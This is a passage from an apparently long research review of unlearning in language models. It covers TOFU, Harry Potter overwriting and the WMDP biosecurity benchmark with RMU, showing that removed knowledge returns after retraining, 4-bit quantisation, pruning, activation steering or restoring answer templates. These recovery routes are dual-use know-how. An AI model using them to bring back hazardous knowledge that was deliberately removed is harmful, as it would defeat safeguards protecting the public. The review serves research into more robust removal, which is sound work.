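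Qian and colleagues tested the idea by unlearning in stages. They divided the forget set into groups A, B and C. They first unlearned A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearned A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearned all three. This should produce separate blocks, so that retraining on C leaves the block on A in place. With dated events and ordinary RMU, retraining on C raised accuracy on A to 54%. With the staged version, accuracy on A stayed at 29%, near guessing. The protection was mostly one-way, since retraining on A still raised accuracy on C to 50%.

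Overlap also mattered in a toy version of the experiment, where a simple classifier had to forget clusters of points on a plane. Retraining on one group of clusters brought back more of another when the groups were mixed together than when Qian and colleagues placed them in separate regions. The shared-block and entanglement explanations are therefore compatible.

The kind of text used for retraining can also affect how much knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger used multiple-choice questions, which Qian and colleagues compared with plain text on the same facts, after ordinary RMU. On MMLU subjects, retraining on one group with multiple-choice questions raised accuracy on the others to 49–53%, while plain text raised it to 62–66%. On dated events the difference was small, with 54–58% for questions and 57–59% for plain text.

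Part of the MMLU gap may be new learning. Qian and colleagues divided the questions at random, so a passage about one chemistry question could easily help the model answer another. A passage about one dated event is less useful for questions about another, and the gap nearly vanished for dated events. Still, a test that retrains only on multiple-choice questions may underestimate how much knowledge RMU leaves in the model.

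### Facts that follow from other facts

Deeb and Roger had to search for facts that say nothing about each other, because most facts do. Suppose that a developer removes "Anna is Ben's mother" from a model that still holds "Ben is Anna's son". A son's parent is either his mother or his father, and Anna is a woman, so the model can work out the missing fact in one step. The developer has to remove "Ben is Anna's son" as well. (Removing the fact that Anna is a woman would also block the inference, but a great many other facts depend on that.)

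If the model also knows that Anna is Clara's mother and that Clara is Ben's full sister, it has a second route to the answer. The developer must then block both routes, and removing either of these two facts blocks the second.

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) tested how well unlearning carries over to such linked questions. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, and unlearned each one using only the direct question. They then asked rephrased questions, reversed questions and questions that need two or three steps of reasoning. The table gives one minus the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so a higher number means more forgetting. In the last column, which covers retained facts, a higher number means more survived. NEDS, which Dahal and colleagues introduced, applies NPO to the target and ordinary training to closely related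 facts.

| Model and method | Direct | Rephrased | Reversed | Multi-step | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 0.074 | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.155 | 0.746 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 0.253 | 0.257 | 0.364 | 0.582 | 0.653 |
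| Gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.971 | 0.322 | 0.778 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 0.717 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.562 | 0.999 | 0.839 |

Gradient ascent on Mistral is the clearest example of the mother-and-son problem. The model almost completely stopped answering the direct question but answered the reversed one slightly better than before. Reversed questions were the most resistant to unlearning in nearly every row. The multi-step scores are harder to interpret, because Mistral was already failing more than half of those questions before any unlearning. NPO raised Llama's score on retained facts from 0.728 to 0.938. Since removal can't add knowledge, the increase probably reflects a change in how the model words its answers.

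Dahal and colleagues also tried removing commonsense links from a second database, ConceptNet, such as what an object is used for. Gradient ascent and NPO removed these less well than they removed Wikidata facts, and Dahal and colleagues suggest that commonsense knowledge lies deeper in the weights. Frequency could also explain the result. The ordinary uses of ordinary objects come up constantly in text, and Krishnan and colleagues used biographies to show that repetition alone makes knowledge harder to remove.

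### Choosing which supporting facts to remove

If a fact can be derived from other facts in many ways, removing all of those other facts would do a lot of damage. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes a way to remove fewer. The method searches the model for chains of facts that support the target, discards chains that don't imply it, and weights each remaining fact by the model's confidence in it. Of the sets of facts that would break every chain if removed, it then finds the one with the lowest total weight, which mathematicians call a minimum cut.

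In the family example, suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 in "Ben is Anna's son", 0.8 in "Anna is Clara's mother" and 0.6 in "Clara is Ben's sister". The first fact must be removed because the target fact can be derived from it alone. The other two facts imply the target only in combination, so it is enough to remove the sister fact, which has the lower confidence. The removed confidence then totals 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, compared with 2.3 for removing all three, and the model keeps the fact that Anna is Clara's mother. However, confidence is only a rough stand-in for collateral loss, because a model can have high confidence in a fact on which nothing else depends.

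The experiments used relationships between Harry Potter characters and two models released in 2026, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 facts with the most supporting chains. The table shows results for NPO combined with training on a retain set. "Chains weakened" is 0 if the model's confidence in the supporting facts is unchanged and 1 if it has lost at least one fact on every chain. "Neighbours unchanged" is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

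| Facts removed | Qwen: chains weakened | Qwen: neighbours unchanged | Gemma: chains weakened | Gemma: neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Removing all the supporting facts broke the chains but also removed many neighbouring facts. When this was done with plain gradient ascent on Gemma, scores for neighbouring facts and general reasoning both fell to zero. Removing only the minimum cut avoided most of this damage. It kept most of the benefit on Qwen but left many chains intact on Gemma. Losing neighbouring facts is expected when the target fact can be derived from others, and the loss grows with the number of facts that have to be removed.

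Removing only the target weakened the supporting chains more than the theory of isolated facts would suggest. With plain gradient ascent on Qwen, the chains weakened by 0.799, although the forget set contained none of the supporting facts. In a tightly linked subject, such damage to neighbouring facts can be helpful. The chains weakened by only 0.109 when the researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the network instead of all its weights.

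The chain score is limited because it measures only the supporting facts, not the target. A model might fail to combine facts it knows, or reach the target by a route the search missed. The search found supporting chains for 96% of the targets on Qwen and 93% on Gemma. As the number of targets rose from 50 to 200, the average score on Qwen fell from 0.99 to 0.73, perhaps because the search covered the additional targets less well.

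### Pruned neurons and scattered circuits

Ablation would be a simpler remedy if a fact or concept were stored in a few identifiable neurons. In an early test, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to label names in text as people, places and so on. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, the labelling score (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the training data, the score was back at 0.915.

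The concept had moved to neurons in earlier layers, which now responded to place names. These neurons had often responded to related concepts before, and many still did. Lo and colleagues concluded that pruning is unlikely to remove a concept permanently.

Their experiment can't show that any knowledge survived the pruning, because they retrained the models on the original labelling task, including place names, which could have taught the concept again. It is also uncertain whether the pruned neurons were special. In another model, DistilGPT2, zeroing a random half of the neurons lowered the labelling score more than zeroing the half most responsive to place names. Nine months later, Deeb and Roger published a design that avoids the retraining problem by testing only on facts left out of the retraining.

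More recent work has looked at the connections between parts of the network instead of single neurons. The connections that matter for a particular answer form its circuit, and researchers find them by altering activations and seeing how much the answer changes. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, used circuits to predict which facts will resist removal. They first ran trial removals and picked out the facts that the model forgot most easily and those that it kept. From these they built an easy reference circuit and a hard one. A new fact's difficulty is then

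D = (1 − s_E) / [ (1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H) ]

where s_E and s_H are the similarities of its circuit to the easy and hard references. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, for example, D is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33, so the fact should be fairly easy to remove.

Cheng and colleagues tested the circuit score on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. The average forgetting score across four unlearning methods was 57.8 for the benchmark's usual forget set, 43.7 for a set that the circuit score rated hard and 61.1 for one that it rated easy. Accuracy on retained facts was 2.4 points lower after removing the hard set than after removing the usual one. The hard set was thus more difficult to remove, and removing it caused more collateral loss, as the entanglement explanation predicts, though the extra loss was small.

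The circuits for easily removed facts relied on a few heavily used connections in the early and middle layers. The circuits for hard-to-remove facts used connections closer to the output and spread over more of the network, so a method has to change more of the network to remove them. Frequency probably doesn't explain this difference, since each invented fact appears about equally often in fine-tuning.

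The study provides only limited evidence about entanglement, for two reasons. The reference circuits came from trial removals on the same collection of facts, so it is less surprising that the score picked out facts that resist removal. Cheng and colleagues also did not measure how many retained facts use the connections in a hard circuit, so a scattered circuit might overlap heavily with retained knowledge or might just be large.

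## Fictional entities: invented authors and Harry Potter

Cheng and colleagues tested their circuit score on TOFU's invented authors, who appear in no book and on no website. A model knows about them only because researchers fine-tuned it on a few thousand questions and answers. The Harry Potter novels, by contrast, appear throughout the text that language models train on, along with reviews, fan sites and encyclopaedia articles about them. If entanglement decides how well a removal works, knowledge of the invented authors should be easy to remove and knowledge of Harry Potter hard. Both have come back after removal, partly for reasons that have little to do with how well connected the knowledge was.

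### Two hundred invented authors

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted a forget set that a model could have learned from only one place. They had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model could predict facts that follow such a pattern, so Maini and colleagues fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

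The benchmark asks for the removal of 2, 10 or 20 authors and the retention of the rest. Because fine-tuning is cheap, it also comes with a reference model, fine-tuned on the retained authors alone. To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author,

R = (average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over five wrong answers) / P(reworded right answer)^(1/length)

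The exponent corrects for the length of the answer. The ratio uses a reworded version of the right answer because fine-tuning makes the original wording unusually probable. If the corrected probabilities are 0.4 for the right answer and 0.1 on average for the wrong ones, R is 0.25. A model that was never trained on the author should favor the right answer less, so its ratios should be closer to 1. A statistical test then compares the two models' ratios over the whole forget set, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as a detectable difference between the models.

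Four simple methods all failed this test when used to remove two authors, even after ten passes through the forget set. With only 40 questions about the two authors, the test would miss a small difference, so the unlearned models must have been quite far from the reference. With larger forget sets, some models did pass, but they were unusable by the time they passed, and several had begun to produce gibberish after two passes through the set.

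Maini and colleagues also measured how much knowledge the model lost outside the forget set. They asked about the retained invented authors, who were closest to the forget set, then about real authors, and then about general world facts. They removed ten invented authors from Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, with gradient difference (GradDiff), which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Scores on the retained authors fell sharply, even though GradDiff trains the model on those authors to protect them. Scores on real authors fell less, and scores on world facts hardly changed. The researchers take this ordering as a sign that the knowledge is entangled.

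Forget–retain overlap predicts this ordering, but the researchers did not measure it, and the three groups differ in more than subject. The model learned about the retained authors in the same short fine-tuning as the forgotten ones, from questions worded the same way. It learned about real authors and world facts much earlier and from far more text. Any of these differences could have produced the same ordering.

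### Answers that return after compression

Compression can reveal suppressed knowledge without the further training that makes relearning tests hard to interpret. Developers often shrink a model before releasing it, either by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantisation) or by setting the smallest weights to zero (pruning). Neither step adds information about an invented author, so if the forgotten answers return, they must still have been in the weights.

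Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, applied seven unlearning methods to an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using TOFU and two other collections. Storing the weights in 8 bits did not bring forgotten content back, but storing them in 4 bits did, even in models that had passed their checks at the original 16 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also treats 4 bits as the difficult case and reports 8-bit results close to those at full precision.

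Simple arithmetic shows why the number of bits matters so much. Suppose that a layer's weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08 and that unlearning moves each of them by 0.0005. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, about 0.011 apart, so only about one weight in twenty crosses into a different value. The rest round to exactly what they would have been without unlearning. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.0006 apart, and four weights in five end up somewhere new. (Real 4-bit formats space their values unevenly, but the principle is the same.)

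A small replication in 2026 added pruning. The table gives the average probability that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to correct answers about the forgotten TOFU authors. This probability was 0.992 before unlearning and 0.104 in the reference model.

| Method | After unlearning | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
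| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

GradDiff had pushed the answers well below the reference level, and pruning a fifth of the weights restored them almost completely. Pruning also reversed most of the damage to retained and general knowledge, raising the model's score from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the reference model's 0.648. A developer who checked only general performance would have thought pruning had improved the model.

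SimNPO had changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff, which probably explains why its unlearning survived 4-bit quantization better. GradDiff had made many of its largest changes to weights that were already close to zero, which pruning removes. The test was informal, and its write-up gives the wrong number of invented authors for TOFU, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern, which Khan and Sohel's 4-bit results support.

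Knowledge can therefore return even when it has few links to other knowledge, if unlearning has changed the weights too little or in the wrong places. Overlap with retained knowledge may still limit what a developer can do about it. None of the methods that Khan and Sohel tried combined strong forgetting, good performance on retained material and resistance to rounding the weights to 4 bits. When forgetting survived the rounding, accuracy on the retain set collapsed. Larger changes to the weights presumably disrupt more of what knowledge about the retained authors depends on, though Khan and Sohel's result doesn't establish that this is the cause.

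The answers can also return without any change to the weights. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into four more languages and trained models to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors. This training changed the internal representations mainly in the later layers, where the model turns its intermediate results into words of a particular language. Xiang and colleagues then used the shift between the original and unlearned models' activations to steer the unlearned model as it answered. Steering along one such direction recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model. A single direction could hardly supply the answers to dozens of separate questions, so the answers were probably still in the weights, suppressed by a shared block like the one Qian and colleagues proposed for dated events.

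### Overwriting the novels

Harry Potter was one of the first large subjects anyone tried to remove from a language model. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) explain why gradient ascent is poorly suited to the task. If the text reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", using gradient ascent to make "Harry" less probable mostly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Knowledge of English alone is enough to predict most of the words in the novels, so the forget set and the retain set overlap within single sentences.

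They therefore wanted to replace each prediction with the one that a model ignorant of the books would have made. They had GPT-4 draw up a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with ordinary substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. They swapped these into the text and recorded what the original model predicted at each position. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books, so that it leaned even more heavily towards Harry Potter. Wherever this reinforced copy scored a word higher than the original had, they lowered the word's score:

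v_generic = v − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v), with α = 5

Here v is the original model's score for a possible next word, computed on the text with the substitutions. Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 11 in the reinforced copy, and "his" scores 8 in the original and 7.5 in the copy. The generic score of "Ron" drops to 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, while "his" stays at 8 and becomes the new target. Finally, they trained the model on the unaltered text of the novels, with these generic words as the correct answers. Given "Ron and Hermione went", the finished model continued with a trip to the park to play basketball.

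The final training took about one processor-hour, compared with 184,000 processor-hours for the original training of Llama 2. A measure of familiarity with the books, based on completions of 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 0.026. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more. They suspected that the books' distinctive names had made the knowledge easier to remove and doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction.

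### What the overwriting left behind

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested a model that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The removal held up fairly well on the familiarity measure. When they prompted the model in Spanish or Russian, it was still less familiar with the books than the original model was, and prompts designed to get around the unlearning raised its familiarity only modestly.

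On trivia, by contrast, the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions and only a little worse when choosing between two answers. Lynch and colleagues point out that the familiarity score rises when the model uses words specific to Harry Potter, which the method trains it to avoid. Choosing between A and B doesn't require those words. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right answer from the model's internal activations. The probes did as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, and somewhat worse for hard ones.

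Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, raised familiarity nearly to the original model's level. Some of that gain must be new learning, because the sentences are full of names that count toward the familiarity score. A proper control would be a Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter, which only Meta could have produced. Without this control, the trivia result is also slightly weaker, since a model can reject some implausible answers without having been trained on the books.

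The removal also reduced the model's familiarity with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich had expected to lose some material about the books, and a developer might count the films as part of the forget set, but English mythology clearly belongs in the retain set. General benchmarks had not revealed this loss, which occurred even though the method left much of the target knowledge in place.

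Exact passages can return as well. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* and then made it unlearn them. Further training on general encyclopaedia-style text about Harry Potter could make the model reproduce memorised text word for word. The new text described the main characters and did not contain the passages. The obvious explanation is that related facts reactivate one another.

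### Sentence form and topic

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon and colleagues tested that explanation on TOFU. They unlearned ten authors and focused on questions that give a birthplace and birth date and ask for the author's full name. They then trained the model on one of two question sets. The first covered other facts about the same ten authors, such as their genres and awards. The second used the same wording as the full-name questions, but was about retained authors.

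| Further training (steps) | Names recovered: same authors, other questions | Names recovered: other authors, same wording |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

A reference model that had never seen the ten authors recovered no names from either set, so the returning names came from the unlearned model's own weights rather than from learning the question format. The result for the same-author questions is surprising because some of them contain the missing information in reverse. Training on a question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born did not help the model name the author born in Kuwait City. With only ten forgotten authors, though, each name changes the result by about ten points.

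Yoon and colleagues explain the difference by dividing each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name itself. All the forgotten questions and answers follow much the same template, so every unlearning step weakens it, and the model loses the template faster than the names. When the researchers supplied the opening of the answer, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names restores the template, and the model can then produce the forgotten names again.

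They then reworded the forget questions in many different ways before unlearning. The names no longer shared a template, and after 50 unlearning steps none of them returned. Supplying the opening of the answer no longer brought them back either. The model also lost less of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Compared with unlearning on the original questions, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 0.10 to 0.41 for retained invented authors, from 0.26 to 0.43 for real authors and from 0.84 to 0.86 for world facts.

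These figures show the same ordering by distance that Maini and colleagues found, and suggest that much of it comes from wording. The retained TOFU authors lost the most and gained the most from the rewording, even though their relation to the forgotten authors had not changed. Part of the gain may simply be because the reworded set needed fewer unlearning steps, which left less time for damage.

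The same thing seemed to happen with Harry Potter. After unlearning by gradient ascent on fan discussions and trivia, training on passages about the main characters restored little, although the passages contained answers to five of the ten test questions. Training on questions about other stories in the same form as the test questions, such as one asking for Frodo Baggins's birthday, restored a lot. This experiment is weaker than the one on TOFU because it had no control and another language model graded how well each response answered the question. Some scores also ended up higher than before unlearning, which returning knowledge alone could not explain, so the model was probably also learning how to answer trivia questions.

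These results are consistent with forget–retain overlap as an explanation. Questions with the same wording produced more similar activations in the unlearned model than questions about the same author did, and they pushed the weights in more similar directions. In the two-fact memory, questions with the same wording would have similar keys. The experiments show that overlap cannot be judged by subject alone, because two texts about unrelated people can use much the same structure in the network.

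### Links between characters and between senators

A subject's internal links might still determine which of its facts survive removal. Shah and colleagues compared Harry Potter with a non-fictional subject, the US senators of 2000 to 2010. Their Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities, such as characters and places, and 35,922 links, each joining two entities that occur in the same chapter. The senators' graph, built from Wikipedia articles, has 1,550 entities and 53,835 links. They describe the senators' graph as denser, but the difference is small, with about 4.5% of all possible links present, compared with 4.3% in the Harry Potter graph.

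They wrote or collected 300 prompts for each subject and made three more versions of each, which appealed to emotion, logic or authority. Written as a formula, their connectedness score for a prompt is

score = Σ (mentions of the entity) × 0.85^(links to the nearest central entity)

A prompt that names two central characters, Harry and Hermione, and a minor character two links away scores 1 + 1 + 0.85², or about 2.7. Four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered all the prompts before unlearning, after unlearning with Eldan and Russinovich's overwriting method, and after unlearning by gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set. A panel of language models graded how factual the answers were.

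Before unlearning, better-connected prompts got more factual answers. After overwriting, the relationship was weaker but still positive. After gradient ascent, it was negative for both subjects and all four models.

Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. If one group of weights supports ten facts in the forget set and another supports one, gradient ascent on the whole set pushes on the first group ten times and the second once. The links that made a fact easy to recall therefore expose it to more damage. They argue that overwriting redirects the model's output but leaves the underlying associations in place, so well-connected facts remain easier to recall. A method that suppressed every fact equally would bring the correlation closer to zero but not make it negative.

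The account is plausible, and it fits the Harry Potter relationships in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, where gradient ascent on one fact also weakened the facts supporting it. But the reversal could also have another cause. Gradient ascent trains a model to avoid continuing text like the forget set, and a prompt containing many names from the novels resembles that text more closely. Such a prompt could therefore disrupt the model's answer regardless of which weights store the fact. Shah and colleagues found that better-connected prompts led to more fabricated answers after gradient ascent, as would be expected under either explanation.

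### How much the links explain

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

| Condition | Correlation between connectedness and recall | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | 15% to 26% |
| After overwriting | +0.16 to +0.33 | 3% to 11% |
| After gradient ascent | −0.14 to −0.25 | 2% to 6% |

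The change of sign is consistent, but the score accounts for at most 11% of the variation in recall after unlearning, so a developer could not use it alone to identify the facts likely to leak. Some of the positive relationship may also arise because central characters appear more often in the training text.

Overwriting lowered recall on direct questions about Harry Potter by 18 to 27 percentage points in every model. On the senators, it lowered recall by about 30 points in the two smaller models but by only 8 and 5 points in the two larger ones. The surviving correlation for the senators in the larger models therefore means very little, because a model that has barely changed will keep most of its original correlation. Overwriting's failure on the larger models is also what Eldan and Russinovich had feared for non-fiction, but its success on the smaller ones shows that ordinary names were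 not the only obstacle.

Shah and colleagues' main evidence of cause and effect is an intervention. They took 100 low-scoring and 100 high-scoring prompts on each subject, had a language model rewrite them to raise or lower the score, and tested the unlearned models again on the rewritten prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Recall after overwriting | Recall after gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Low score raised | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
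| High score lowered | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

All four changes go in the predicted direction. However, the intervention altered only the prompts, not the models, so it shows that wording affects what an unlearned model produces. It can't show that a fact's links in the training text made it easier or harder to remove. To test that, researchers would have to train models on texts that link the same facts in different ways.

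The rewriting also changed how much detail the prompts contained. One prompt about Hermione protecting her friends with a spell became a sentence naming the spell, two companions, a house and a battle. Another, which named four students, the Room of Requirement and Lord Voldemort, became a sentence about several students in a hidden room. The more detailed versions give the model facts to repeat, and the vaguer ones no longer identify a particular fact to recall. Graders were asked what percentage of a response was factual, but their instructions included neither the prompt nor a correct answer, so a response could score well without recalling the fact that the developer wanted to remove.

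Some of the figures also conflict with the claim about gradient ascent. Before any rewriting, the high-scoring prompts had a recall of 0.37 and the low-scoring ones 0.13, although the claimed correlation is negative. Prompts that appealed to authority had the highest average scores of the four versions, yet after gradient ascent they raised recall by 5 to 17 points over the plain versions in every model and on both subjects. The negative correlation may hold only among prompts of the same kind. One Harry Potter prompt also has a puzzling score of 71.2. Since each mention adds at most 1, the prompt would need at least 72 mentions. Either it was extraordinarily long or the researchers did not compute the score with the published formula.

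Even a flawless version of this experiment would test how connected facts are within a topic, not forget–retain overlap, the overlap between what a model should forget and what it should keep. The Harry Potter graph omits what the novels share with other fantasy and with ordinary English, which Eldan and Russinovich identified as the source of the difficulty. The results also cannot show whether removing well-connected facts does more harm to a model's other abilities, because Shah and colleagues give a single figure for each model's general ability after unlearning, between 93% and 95% of the original, and do not break it down by fact.

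## Biosecurity knowledge in language models: removed after training or never learned

Much of the work on unlearning concerns knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. If entanglement determines how well removal works, this knowledge should be hard to remove, because it overlaps with the ordinary virology that doctors and students need. Some researchers have tried to remove it from trained models, and others have kept it out of the training data. The two approaches give very different results on the same subject, which raises the question of how much the outcome depends on the subject.

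### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions about material close to dangerous knowledge, because a public test can't include the dangerous knowledge itself. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. 1,273 of the questions are about biology, and the rest are about cybersecurity and chemistry. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the whole set cost more than $200,000 to make. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

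The experts withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Li and colleagues used them as a private test. Zephyr, a model with seven billion weights, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable proxy for knowledge of more hazardous facts. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

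A model can also raise its score on the biology questions without knowing any biology, so a higher score doesn't prove that removed knowledge has returned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

### How RMU scrambles activations

Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the benchmark. It minimises

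L = E_F [ (1/|x|) Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_R [ (1/|x|) Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]

h(t) is the list of activations that one chosen layer produces for token t, and h₀(t) is the same list from an untouched copy of the model. E_F and E_R are averages over texts x in the forget and retain sets, and |x| is the number of tokens in a text. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, chosen once and kept fixed. The number c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how strongly to keep activations on the retain texts close to h₀(t).

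Suppose the layer had only two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10. The target for every token of forget text is then (6, 8). A token with activations (1, 2) adds (1 − 6)² + (2 − 8)² = 61 to the loss, and training reduces this by moving the activations towards (6, 8). For retain text, the loss starts at zero and grows only if the activations drift from their original values. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, but Li and colleagues then found that the direction hardly mattered. The unusual size of the activations stopped the later layers from processing the text.

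The researchers had collected general biology papers for the retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia articles. According to them, the model relearns the removed material when the retain text is too similar to the forget text. Similarly, in the two-fact memory, repairing a close neighbour restores part of the deleted fact. The drawback of using Wikipedia was that little in the training then protected the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

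The table gives the accuracy of three models released in 2023 before and after RMU. All three are far weaker than current models. The last three columns come from MMLU, the general-knowledge exam.

| Model | WMDP biology | All MMLU subjects | College biology | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 |
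| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |

This was a large improvement on older methods. SCRUB, for example, lowered Zephyr's score on the hazardous biology questions only to 43.8% and reduced its general knowledge score to 51.2%. Newer methods do slightly better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents one that results in a lower score than RMU on the hazardous questions and a slightly higher score on MMLU.

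Collateral loss is greater in subjects closer to the forget set. The models lost one or two points on general knowledge, up to five on college biology, and 16 to 35 on virology, where two of them dropped to the level of guessing. Forget–retain overlap predicts this order, although Li and colleagues didn't measure overlap. Better retain text might have prevented some of the damage.

Part of the virology loss may be an unavoidable result of removing hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left the virology questions out of their measure of harmless biology because those questions overlap so much with the hazardous ones. A model that had never read the hazardous papers might also fail some of the virology questions. Without such a model for comparison, nobody can say how much of the 16 to 35 point loss RMU should have avoided.

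### What returns after unlearning

After RMU was applied, probes of the models' activations did only slightly better than chance, and an automated search for prompts that would extract an answer failed. But Li and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the model's score on the cyber questions, and they suggested that RMU, which changes only three layers, may hide knowledge more than it removes it. They considered this weakness acceptable for a company that keeps its weights private and can unlearn as the last step before release. It is serious in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further.

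Later studies found the same for biology. When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some questions about hazardous subjects, accuracy also recovered on questions they had held back. Even unrelated training can raise the score. An informal experiment in 2026 trained each of six unlearned versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. In the table, IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know, and ILU is an addition meant to help unlearning survive later training.

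| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

Unlearning with GradDiff had broken the model, and the mathematics training partly repaired it, raising its general knowledge score by 30 points. The rise in its biology score therefore isn't evidence that the removed biology knowledge returned. The other five models' biology scores rose without a comparable general improvement.

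Training on school mathematics can't teach a model virology, but it might restore the model's ability to guess well. Three of those five models finished between 40% and 50%, close to the 46% that a model could get by picking the longest answer. The other two, RMU and its variant, finished well above that level, so only their results clearly show that facts returned.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions overstates how much usable knowledge returns, at least in models that unlearning has damaged. In a second test on the same models, the experimenter altered activations instead of retraining, then read the explanations for questions that the two RMU models now got right. The reasoning supported only 40% of these recovered answers in one model and 47% in the other. The other explanations contradicted themselves or chose the correct letter without supporting it. A smaller check after the mathematics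 training showed a similar pattern. However, even answers that had been right throughout had sound reasoning only 60% to 63% of the time, so much of the incoherence came from the unlearning.

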